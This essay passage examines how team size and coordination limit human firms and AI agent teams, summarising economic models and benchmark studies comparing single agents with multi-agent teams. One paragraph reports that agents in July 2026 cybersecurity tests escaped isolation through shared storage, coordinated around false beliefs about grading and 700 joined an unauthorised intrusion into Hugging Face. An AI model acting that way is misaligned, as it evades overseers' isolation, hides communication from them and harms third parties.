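Rising pay hardly limits an AI team, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a model for about the same price per copy as one, at least while chips are available. But organising more work is difficult and leads to mistakes, which could limit an orchestrator as much as a human manager.

### How far to divide the work

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit. In their model, $n$ equally talented people share out all the tasks that a product requires. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks and can spend more time learning each one, so output per person rises. But each person also has to coordinate with more colleagues, and more people have a chance to shirk or to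 pass on misleading information. A simple version is

$$\text{net output per person} = A\,n^{\theta} - C(n)$$

where $A$ rises with general knowledge, $\theta$ measures how much people gain from time spent learning a task, and $C(n)$ is the coordination cost per person.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, $A$ is 10 and each person's coordination cost is 1 per team member. A person working alone nets 9. A team of 25 nets 50 − 25 = 25 per person, which is the maximum, and a team of 100 nets nothing because coordination uses up all its output. If the cost per member halves, the best team size rises from 25 to 100. It also rises to 100 if $A$ doubles, so the model predicts more specialisation as knowledge grows. At most about 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth.

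Most pediatricians don't specialise in particular childhood diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to consult several specialists to find out. Some do specialise in childhood cancer or liver disease, because those diseases require a lot of knowledge. Becker and Murphy make a similar point about historians. Someone who studied only a few years of history would know them extremely well, but would constantly have to consult experts on the years before and after. Studying a longer, more self-contained period reduces that need. The designers of a collection of narrow AI systems face both problems, because they have to match tasks to parts and decide where one part ends and the next begins.

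People divide knowledge among themselves mainly because each person has limited time to learn. A doctor who studies liver disease has less time for other illnesses. This reason is much weaker for general AI models, because a developer can train one model on all of medicine and copy it. If a copy gains nothing by concentrating on fewer tasks, $\theta$ is zero, and under this model of teams the best team has one member. However, general AI models still gain something from specialised training, and a team may work faster or more cheaply for other reasons.

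### Hierarchies and scarce attention

In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, firms use hierarchies to save the time of experts, whose knowledge is rare and expensive. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and solves 90% of them, and an expert needs a tenth of a day for each of the rest. One expert can then support 100 workers. If the workers solve only 80%, the expert can support 50.

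Narrow AI systems could take the place of the workers in Garicano's model, with a general system as the expert. This would cost much less than running the general system on every problem. But the workers in the model know when they can't solve a problem. A loan calculator given the wrong kind of question may return a wrong number instead of passing the question to the general system.

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) examines how long a hierarchy takes to reach a decision. It treats managers as processors with limited capacity, and measures an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it needs and how long they take. Suppose a firm has to add up 1,024 sales figures, and a manager needs a minute to add one number to a total. One manager takes about 17 hours. If 32 managers take 32 figures each, they finish their subtotals in 32 minutes and need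 five more one-minute rounds to combine them in pairs, so the job takes 37 minutes. With 512 managers it takes 11 minutes, and adding more managers doesn't shorten it further. Each time the firm doubles both its sales figures and its managers, it needs another round, which adds a minute to the delay.

Delay matters because conditions change while managers process information. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that large organisations have two informational advantages: they can pool different risks, and they can share information and its cost. They also find that large organisations make less use of recent information because processing takes time. Firms can reduce this problem by letting local managers decide with fresher but less complete information, though the decisions are then less consistent.

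*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of an employee at the retailer Target, who can try to stop a thief as quickly as anyone else could, but only because nobody has to consult the organisation first. The company's collective intelligence contributes only what managers worked out beforehand, possibly over months, such as the procedure and the decision to place an employee there.

### Small and large teams in science

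Science offers a way to study team size on a large scale, because papers list their authors and the earlier work they used. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested whether small teams are more likely to open new directions. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2019 covers 65 million papers, patents and software products. For each paper, they counted three kinds of later paper: $a$ that cite it but none of its references, $b$ that cite both, and $c$ that cite only its references. The disruption index is

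$$D = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

$D$ is close to 1 if later authors cite a paper without its sources, which suggests that the paper has replaced them, and close to −1 if they cite it together with its sources, which suggests that it developed an existing line of work.

As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers dropped by about 70 percentiles on this measure. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises the other findings. Teams of three or fewer drew more on older and less popular ideas, while large teams built on recent, prominent ones, often ones that small teams had discovered. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to how much risk each kind of team tolerates.

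Other researchers have disputed the result ever since. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that, after controls for time and the growing number of citations, disruption rises very slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Nearly all papers have scores close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can move a paper by many percentiles. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) replies that the critics counted citations for only five years. Small teams' work tends to gain recognition later, and the original pattern returns when citations are counted for longer.

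In October 2026, the debate turned to the length of reference lists. If a later paper has a 2% chance of citing each of an earlier paper's references, its chance of citing at least one of them is 33% when the list has 20 entries and 70% when it has 60. Large teams tend to write longer lists, so their papers could look less disruptive for that reason alone. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) concludes that the small-team advantage is largely an artefact of list length, and notes that large teams have made many of the recognised breakthroughs of recent decades. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the critics' alternative measure counts development as disruption. They find that larger teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work when reference lists are the same length.

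Experts disagree about whether larger teams produce more or fewer new ideas across tens of millions of papers, so this effect is a poor basis for claims about AI. Even an undisputed correlation wouldn't show that adding people suppresses new ideas, because scientists choose team size to suit the problem.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, accepts that some existing corporations might count as superintelligent, but only in a limited sense. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. No individual could do either, but both jobs split into pieces that a person can handle. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. The site also argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, which Einstein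 did. In Bostrom's terms, corporations come close to collective superintelligence but have neither speed nor quality superintelligence.

Whether the physicists would fail depends on what "average" means. If each of 10,000 physicists has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding the decisive idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. If the idea is beyond all of them, the chance is zero however many join. Physicists with the same training would tend to miss the idea for the same reasons, which lowers the 63%. The group would also have to recognise the idea once someone had it, and hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups often overlook what only one member knows.

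The mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with the geometry of general relativity. Other people could supply parts of the theory, but someone had to understand how the parts fitted together. A group can give that job to its best member, but the group then depends on how much that person can understand.

It is unclear how much poor coordination has slowed science. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of major advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so total output had hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that researchers can't absorb most of what their colleagues publish. Another commenter, a graphene researcher, replied that easy discoveries are made first. Their first graphene experiment had been simple,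 but each later one was far more complicated. They also doubted that science could keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s. Both explanations fit the decline in output per scientist, but only the first implies that better coordination would reverse much of it.

A 1999 chess game shows how well a crowd can play. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the moves, with about a day for each vote. Four young experts recommended moves. One of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, also collected analysis that volunteers had posted on a message board, and on the tenth move the crowd played a new idea of hers. Kasparov won, but only after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

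The crowd played far better than its average voter, and probably better than any of its four advisers would have alone. This counts against the view that a group can't exceed its best member at work that requires insight. But chess suits a crowd unusually well, because volunteers can analyse different lines separately and others can check a promising move by looking for a refutation. Voting would probably have achieved little without Krush, who had to understand the position well enough to combine the analysis. The crowd also needed a day for each move, so it would have had no chance in a game at one second per move.

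### A model of competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates two abilities that the corporation debate tends to mix. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, for example by communicating clearly. The paper's central result is that competence determines how much each worker produces, while coordination determines how output changes as a firm grows.

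Their introductory example has a small economy with coders and writers. Coders have a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1, and writers have the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill $c$ and average writing skill $w$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/c + 1/w}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either skill is low. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. The paper calls this gain "mosaic intelligence".

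The example can also be used to compare a general system with a team of specialists. A system with a skill of 3 in both tasks has a competence of 3, so it beats every coder and every writer but loses to a firm that combines them. At the same level of coordination, it would have to exceed 5 in both skills to win. Tests that compare an AI model with one person at a time would not reveal the loss to the firm. But the example includes only two known tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when a new task appears that no specialist covers.

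For a firm with $m$ workers whose average coordination is $y$, output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

The exponential factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The factor $(1+m)^y$ is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, and the last factor reflects how each worker has to split attention among more colleagues. If $y$ is below 1, the last two factors together shrink as the firm grows. Output per worker peaks where the gain from one more worker equals this loss:

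$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-y}{1+m} \qquad\text{so}\qquad m^{*} = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size $m^{*}$, because it multiplies output by the same factor at every size. The table shows the best size and the output per worker at that size.

| Coordination $y$ | Best size | Output per worker, competence 1.8 | Output per worker, competence 5 |
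|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 10.4 | approaches 28.8 |

Coders and writers have a coordination $y$ of 0.75. Six coders and six writers therefore produce the most in two mixed firms of six, which make 165 units in total, compared with 159 for a single firm of twelve. If $y$ equals 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, although the gain levels off. If $y$ exceeds 1, output per worker grows without limit as the firm grows, and Imas and colleagues call such workers "supercooperative".

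The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of 1 in both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone produces about 2.3 units, less than anyone else. Adding one to a firm with three coders and three writers raises total output from 83 to 91 units. Similarly, a good orchestrator could add more to a team than you would expect from its own benchmark results.

Imas and colleagues then add AI agents that firms can copy without limit at a fixed price. If the AI matches the average person in competence and coordination, AI firms do best with about seven copies. If its task skills rise above those of every human, each copy produces more, but the best number is still about seven. If its coordination rises above 1 instead, a single giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market, even if the AI's task skills are modest. Human specialists can still find work in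 smaller markets, where demand is too limited for a giant firm to benefit from its size. As AI coordination improves further, the giant firm eventually shrinks, because fewer agents can produce everything customers will buy.

Better task skills leave the best size unchanged only if the mix of workers stays the same. A more skilled AI may lead firms to replace some people or hire more human coordinators, which changes average coordination and therefore size. Small changes in coordination can also have sudden effects. In one version of the example, the AI has a skill of 4 in both tasks while its coordination gradually improves from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

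Imas and colleagues stress repeatedly that none of this is a forecast. They chose the 1.75 and the skill levels to illustrate the mechanism, and they call the formula somewhat ad hoc. They also expect that in practice regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity will keep a single firm from growing without end.

The model also treats coordination as a fixed trait of each agent. In experiments with AI teams, the same agents gained a lot from working together on parallel tasks and almost nothing on sequential ones. A realistic $y$ would therefore also depend on the task and the links between agents. It could be near 1 for translating unrelated letters but far lower for designing an industrial plant.

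### Whether copies escape human limits

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations become less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so handoffs lose information. They may also advance their own careers at the firm's expense. Copies of one AI model share weights, can pass on their entire working text and can all pursue one objective. They need no salary or promotion, and they avoid much of the training that new staff need, which is one cause of Brooks's law.

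These advantages have limits. Copies still make more mistakes as their contexts grow, and they can fail to mention facts that the others lack. Developers also have to give copies a common objective, and copies that serve different users may not have one.

Measurements suggest that current AI teams coordinate worse than the people in the example. Imas and colleagues cite 2026 estimates by Ord in which a team's output is proportional to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents achieve only three to five times as much as one. This power corresponds to $y$ in the example's formula for large firms, which would put the best team size between 2.4 and 4.5 copies. These sizes are only illustrative, and the estimates leave out the time agents save by working in parallel.

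The paper also cites a similar assessment from September 2026 by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. He attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time. OpenAI's researchers had found that agents trained as a group easily settle into working independently, because this is simpler to learn than a useful division of labour.

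Copies can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a storage area they all shared and used it as a message board. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents exchanged 70,000 messages centred on false beliefs about how the testers would grade them, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. These agents agreed too readily on a mistake, whereas economists usually worry that employees' interests will diverge as a firm grows. A higher $y$ would have made the agents more effective, but their shared belief would still have been false.

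### Standard interfaces and the number of connections

Coase's argument also applies to links between firms. If AI agents make it cheap to buy work from outside, a company needs fewer employees or agents of its own. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that in fast-changing fields this will split large firms into many small specialists connected by a thin layer of shared software.

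Their argument depends on how many connections the specialists need. If each of $n$ services needs its own adapter for every other service, the number of connections grows roughly with $n^2$, like the channels between workers in Brooks's argument. If each service connects once to a common standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, the number grows only with $n$. For 100 services, the standard reduces the count from 4,950 to 100, and adding another service takes one new connection instead of 100.

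Earlier attempts to build software this way often disappointed. Two services could use the same name for data fields that meant different things, and central systems that translated between fixed formats broke whenever one format changed. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to do better, because the models can interpret an unfamiliar format and write a new adapter when needed.

Fewer connections don't guarantee that the combined result is right, however. For a task that involves $k$ services, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

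$$v = b\,k^{\gamma} + d\,q\,k^{2}$$

The first term covers checks on each service's own work. It grows slowly, with $\gamma$ below 1, if the same tests can be reused for many tasks. The second term covers checks that the services' results fit together, where $q$ is the share of services whose results depend on each other. The constants $b$ and $d$ set how much work each kind of check takes.

Suppose $b$ and $d$ are 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With 16 services whose results are independent, checking takes 4 units of work. This rises to about 30 units if $q$ is 10% and 132 if $q$ is 50%. The standard interface has the same number of connections in each case, but it no longer reduces the work much when the results depend heavily on each other.

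Klein and Wieczorek conclude that the arrangement fails if this dependence grows in proportion to the number of services. It can't grow that way for long, because $q$ is a share and can't exceed 1. But the amount of checking also grows with the square of $k$ if $q$ stays the same while tasks involve more services, so the arrangement can fail more easily than their wording suggests. They expect it to succeed in research, analysis and other work that people can review and reverse, and to fail in financial settlement and safety-critical control. The chemical plant mostly belongs in the second group. Even if the chemistry, engineering and finance systems all used one protocol, someone would still have to check how every change of pressure affects the walls and the loan.

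The hypothesis has little evidence so far. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds this kind of software, mention only early signs, such as how quickly a new tool can be connected through the Model Context Protocol. They propose two tests. As the number of services grows, the work of adding another should stay about the same, and so should the total coordination cost per task.

Coase's rule allows for both their prediction of many small firms and the giant AI firm in the model by Imas and colleagues. AI may reduce the cost of organising work inside a firm as well as the cost of buying it from outside, and firms will grow or shrink depending on which falls further. Klein and Wieczorek accept this and expect large firms to grow where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. They expect small specialists to win in fields such as law and medicine, because a specialist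 can spread the cost of keeping up to date across hundreds of clients. A general model that its developer updates for every field at once would weaken that advantage.

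## Measured comparisons of one agent with a team

Developers can compare one AI agent with a team of agents by giving both the same tasks and running both on the same model. Nobody can run the same test on a firm, since that would mean repeating a year with one employee in place of the whole staff.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives the single agent and the team the same model, tools and total budget, so that only the organisation differs. The single agent should also get any useful advice in the team's role descriptions, as it did in the skill-library study, which turned each role into a skill.

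The computing budget is the hardest part of the comparison to match. Four agents that each work as long as a single agent use four times the computation, so they may do better even if dividing the work doesn't help. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic in which an orchestrator with parallel sub-agents beat a single agent by 90% on an internal research test. Much of that gain came from the extra tokens the sub-agents used. The organisation trained in *Avalon-M1* likewise lost most of its lead once a single agent had to write as many tokens as it did.

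An equal budget can also mean either equal tokens or equal time. Ten agents working in parallel for one minute may use as many tokens as one agent working for ten minutes, but the user waits ten times as long for the single agent. If a comparison matches time instead, the team has the advantage of using more computation.

### One agent and four kinds of team

Researchers from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a large comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight models on two more. Each model worked in five arrangements, which makes 260 configurations:

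- a single agent
- an independent team, in which three agents work without exchanging messages and a final step joins their outputs
- a debating team, in which three agents exchange arguments over three rounds
- an orchestrated team, in which an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets its agents message each other

The table shows average success rates for the single agent and three of the teams.

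| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Debating team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Planning in a video game | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 32% | 35% |

Across all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. The orchestrated team scored 0.631 on financial analysis, 81% above the single agent's 0.349, while the independent team scored 0.170 on planning, 70% below the single agent's 0.568.

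The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, a single agent searched the news, then looked at company filings, and ran out of steps before it had done enough research. In the team, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The planning tasks come from Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team split this into three assignments. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single step to look up. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third crafted the wall, the only necessary assignment. The other two added messages to write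 and read, and they saved no time because the crafting still had to wait for the recipe.

### How much the teams spent

The researchers measured overhead by counting the extra turns of reasoning a team took compared with a single agent:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}$$

| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% |
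| Independent team | 11.4 | 58% |
| Debating team | 26.1 | 263% |
| Orchestrated team | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid team | 44.3 | 515% |

The paper also calls this communication overhead, but the independent agents sent each other no messages and still took 58% more turns. The figures therefore include repeated work as well as coordination.

The single agent and the teams may not have had equal computing budgets. The paper reports that all arrangements used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but it also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The step limits differed too. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while the orchestrated team's three agents could each take three steps in each of five rounds, or 45 in total. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on planning are harder to attribute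 to unequal budgets, because the teams did worse despite apparently having more computation.

Overhead also limited the useful size of a team. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the debating team did best with fewer agents.

### The 45% threshold

The researchers fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In simplified form, the part that gives the effect of team size is

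$$(0.040 - 0.236\,s) \times \ell$$

Here $\ell$ rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, and $s$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at $s = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that rate and hurt above it. If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time, a team can gain at most 20 percentage points, but it still has to coordinate.

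In some of the software results, working in a team helped a weaker model but hurt a stronger one. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 problems alone and 7 with an orchestrated team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and 10 with a team. The Stanford comparison with equal thinking budgets also found that teams gained more when they ran on weaker models, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

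The exact figure of 45% deserves little confidence, however. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so if the other number stays fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The term that contains $s$ is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The paper calls the threshold effect its most robust finding, but the term that remains significant under this stricter test only links the single agent's score to success in general. That may just mean that tasks that are hard for one agent are also hard for several.

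Chance could also produce part of the pattern. With 20 problems, a model's score can easily be 20 points too high or too low. Even if the team makes no difference, a single agent that was lucky will tend to look better than its team, and an unlucky one will tend to look worse.

The complete formula explains about 37% of the variation in success rates on data held back from the fitting ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, had an $R^2$ of 0.513, according to Google's January 2026 summary. The fit got worse when the researchers added two benchmarks, which suggests that the formula was partly specific to the original four.

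It does better at ranking arrangements. For new configurations on benchmarks it had already seen, it picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But in a test of three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each one.

The researchers also concluded that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many tools, but their own scores don't support this well. The debating team beat the single agent on the office tasks, which involve 16 tools, while the orchestrated team did clearly worse than the single agent on the command-line tasks, which involve two. Whether a task's steps depend on each other seems to be a better guide to how well a team will do than the number of tools.

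### Two ways to count errors

The study contains two measures of how much teams multiply errors, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. One divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. On average, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18$$

The independent team therefore failed about 18% more often. The researchers put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

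The other measure uses the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for the orchestrated team, 7.8 for the debating team and 17.2 for the independent team. Google's summary presented the 17.2 as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Readers could easily take this to mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which is impossible because single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks. The ratio of failure rates is a safer guide, partly because it is unclear what the 17.2 means for agents that never communicate. When the same study sorted errors by type, it found no coordination failures in independent teams.

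Even that ratio understates how well independent agents can do. The final step in these teams joined the three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake could end up in the answer even if the other two were right. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time.

Orchestrators caught some mistakes. Agents omitted something already established at rates of 16% to 25% in the baseline and 8% in orchestrated teams. One would expect handoffs to cause this kind of error, so a second reader can evidently make up for some of the information lost in messages. Hybrid teams had more channels, but 12% of their errors were coordination failures, compared with 2% for orchestrated teams.

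The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and single agents have improved a lot since. Ren and colleagues mention frontier models that solve more than 80% of the problems on SWE-bench, the family of software tests the study used for its repair tasks. If a threshold near 45% exists, most current models exceed it on that kind of problem, and teams should be useful mainly for harder work.

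### Messages that arrive during the work

*AgentRadio*, published by Ren and colleagues in July 2026, used a harder task. Each of its 124 questions is about how a large piece of software behaves, and an agent usually has to build the software, run it and trace what happens across many files. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a list written by experts. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 met all the criteria on 32% of the questions.

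Ren and colleagues then added one element of teamwork at a time:

| Arrangement | Opus 4.6 | Cost per question | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 32.3% | $2.96 | 29.0% | $0.42 |
| Best of six single-agent runs | 37.9% | $17.76 | 31.4% | $2.52 |
| Four agents that divide the question | 39.5% | $5.38 | 31.4% | $0.77 |
| The same, with a negotiated plan and mutual review | 51.6% | $15.59 | 39.5% | $1.93 |
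| The same, with messages during the work | 62.1% | $19.45 | 50.8% | $2.46 |

Simply dividing the question improved results overall but worsened them where the parts were closely connected. On questions about a system's overall design, the Opus team answered 13 of 44, while the single agent answered 15. The team answered 24 when its agents explored the software separately and agreed on a plan before dividing the work, and 30 when they also exchanged messages during the work.

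The last step adds asynchronous messages. Without them, the agents in practice send nothing to each other until they have finished. In AgentRadio, a small background program waits for messages for each agent. When another agent mentions it, the message appears before its next step, without interrupting a running command. The background program isn't a language model, so waiting uses no tokens until a message arrives. Anthropic's 2025 research system had no such channel, according to Ren and colleagues. Its orchestrator waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they ran.

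One question concerned MinIO, a data storage program. Five of the 16 criteria for the answer required records of individual requests, which MinIO doesn't print by default. When the agents worked without messaging each other, one tried to turn the records on, used the wrong setting and gave up without telling anyone. Another found the right setting but never suggested using it. In the final review, all four agents approved the statement that no such records existed. When the agents could message each other during the work, one turned the records on and immediately sent them to the others, and the answer met all 16 criteria instead of 11.

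The silent agents resemble the members of a hidden-profile group, who fail to mention what only they know. Background listening made it easy for agents to share a discovery when it seemed useful, but it could not help when no agent made the discovery. On a question about Grafana, a program for displaying data, four of the nine criteria required the conclusion that certain things do not happen automatically. No agent reached it in either version, and both answers met the other five criteria.

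The gain from background listening is fairly well supported. With Opus 4.6, the team that used it correctly answered 15 questions that the silent team got wrong, and missed only two that the silent team got right. In repeated runs on 30 questions, its worst run scored higher than the best run of any other arrangement.

It is less certain that the team beat an equally expensive single agent. The "best of six" is the best complete run out of six, not the best answer to each question. If different runs succeeded on different questions, a selector that picked the best answer to each one could have scored well above 37.9%. Ren and colleagues also did not test a single agent that had six times the budget to work longer, or one that wrote notes and cleared its context between parts of the question. They report that a single agent on the newer Opus 4.8 reached 57.2%, so an improved model closed more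 than four fifths of the gap without teamwork.

### Teams that build whole applications

A test with much more recent models gave smaller gains. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and as teams. Each application needs a database, an interface and the code that connects them, so the work divides naturally, but the parts have to work together. In each team, a lead agent could give work to up to five sub-agents at once. Other agents then clicked through each finished application to see which functions worked.

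| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single agent | Score, team | Cost, single agent | Cost, team | Minutes, single agent | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

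In Vals AI's tests, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The only statistically significant gain from using a team was Sol's 7.3 points at medium effort. Opus gained 3.4 points at maximum effort for an extra $98 per application, but that gain could easily be due to chance because Vals AI ran each arrangement only once.

All four single agents scored far above 45%, so the older study's threshold would predict that no team should help, but Sol's team at medium effort did. The results still fit a looser version of the idea, because the only clear gain was over the single agent with the most room to improve. The teams spent more than the single agents, so the test can't show how much of that gain came from dividing the work.

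Most of the team's extra cost came from repeated reading, while the messages sub-agents wrote to each other made up a small part of the bill. Each sub-agent keeps the specification and its own progress in its context, and the system sends that context to the model again at every step. At maximum effort, the sub-agents in a typical Opus team read 224 million tokens of this repeated text per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

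The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application within the first few minutes, had sub-agents build the parts at the same time and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. The agreement resembles the negotiated plan that helped in AgentRadio, but each wave had to wait for the previous one, so the Opus teams took longer than one agent.

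### More agents or more reasoning

The results for Sol allow a rough comparison between spending more on extra agents and spending more on longer reasoning by one agent. Compared with one agent at medium effort, a team scored 7.3 points higher for an extra $1.85, or about four points per dollar. One agent at maximum effort scored 11.4 points higher for an extra $3.60, or about three points per dollar. The team was slightly cheaper per point and took a third of the time, but longer reasoning reached a higher score. For Opus, neither made a significant difference. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored about as well as Sol's best team for less than half the price, so switching models was a better use of the money than adding agents or reasoning for longer.

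Such comparisons depend on how much reasoning one agent can do before more stops helping. According to Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), some models improve with more computation only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, while some newer ones keep improving well beyond it. A team is most attractive with the first kind of model, because several agents can still benefit from more computation when one agent no longer can. With the second kind, a team has to compete with an agent that continues to improve. Tillman expects developers to extend the gains from extra computation partly by making better use of multiple agents.

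Ord's estimates of how a team's output grows with its size imply that each additional agent contributes less than the one before. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms will dramatically increase capability. The largest teams in the controlled tests had only nine agents, too few to show whether Naam is right.

### Small agents against a large one

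All the teams so far had members as capable as the single agent they competed with. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues) is the 2026 study that comes closest to testing weaker and more specialised members. It compared a team of models with 8 billion parameters each with a single agent running on a model with 32 billion. The team's orchestrator could call on three sub-agents, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The sub-agents never communicated with each other. The single agent used the same tools directly.

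The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator or single agent could reason before acting.

| Test | Small single agent | Small team | Large single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with tools (GAIA) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
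| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 4.0 or less | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The small team tied with the large agent on one test, won on one and lost narrowly on three. The conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes small teams as consistently better, which these figures don't support. A tie with a model four times the size would still be valuable, especially as the team took about nine seconds per question on average, while the large agent took 34.

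Once the orchestrator could reason, it solved the mathematics problems without calling any sub-agents, so its win there did not come from collaboration. Unlike the single agents, it had a structured memory that kept a plan of the problem and a short record of earlier steps. When Żywot and colleagues removed this memory, the score fell from 55% to 37%, below that of the small single agent. Removing the coding sub-agent instead raised it to 60%. The comparison therefore varied both collaboration and memory, and in mathematics the memory seems to explain the whole difference.

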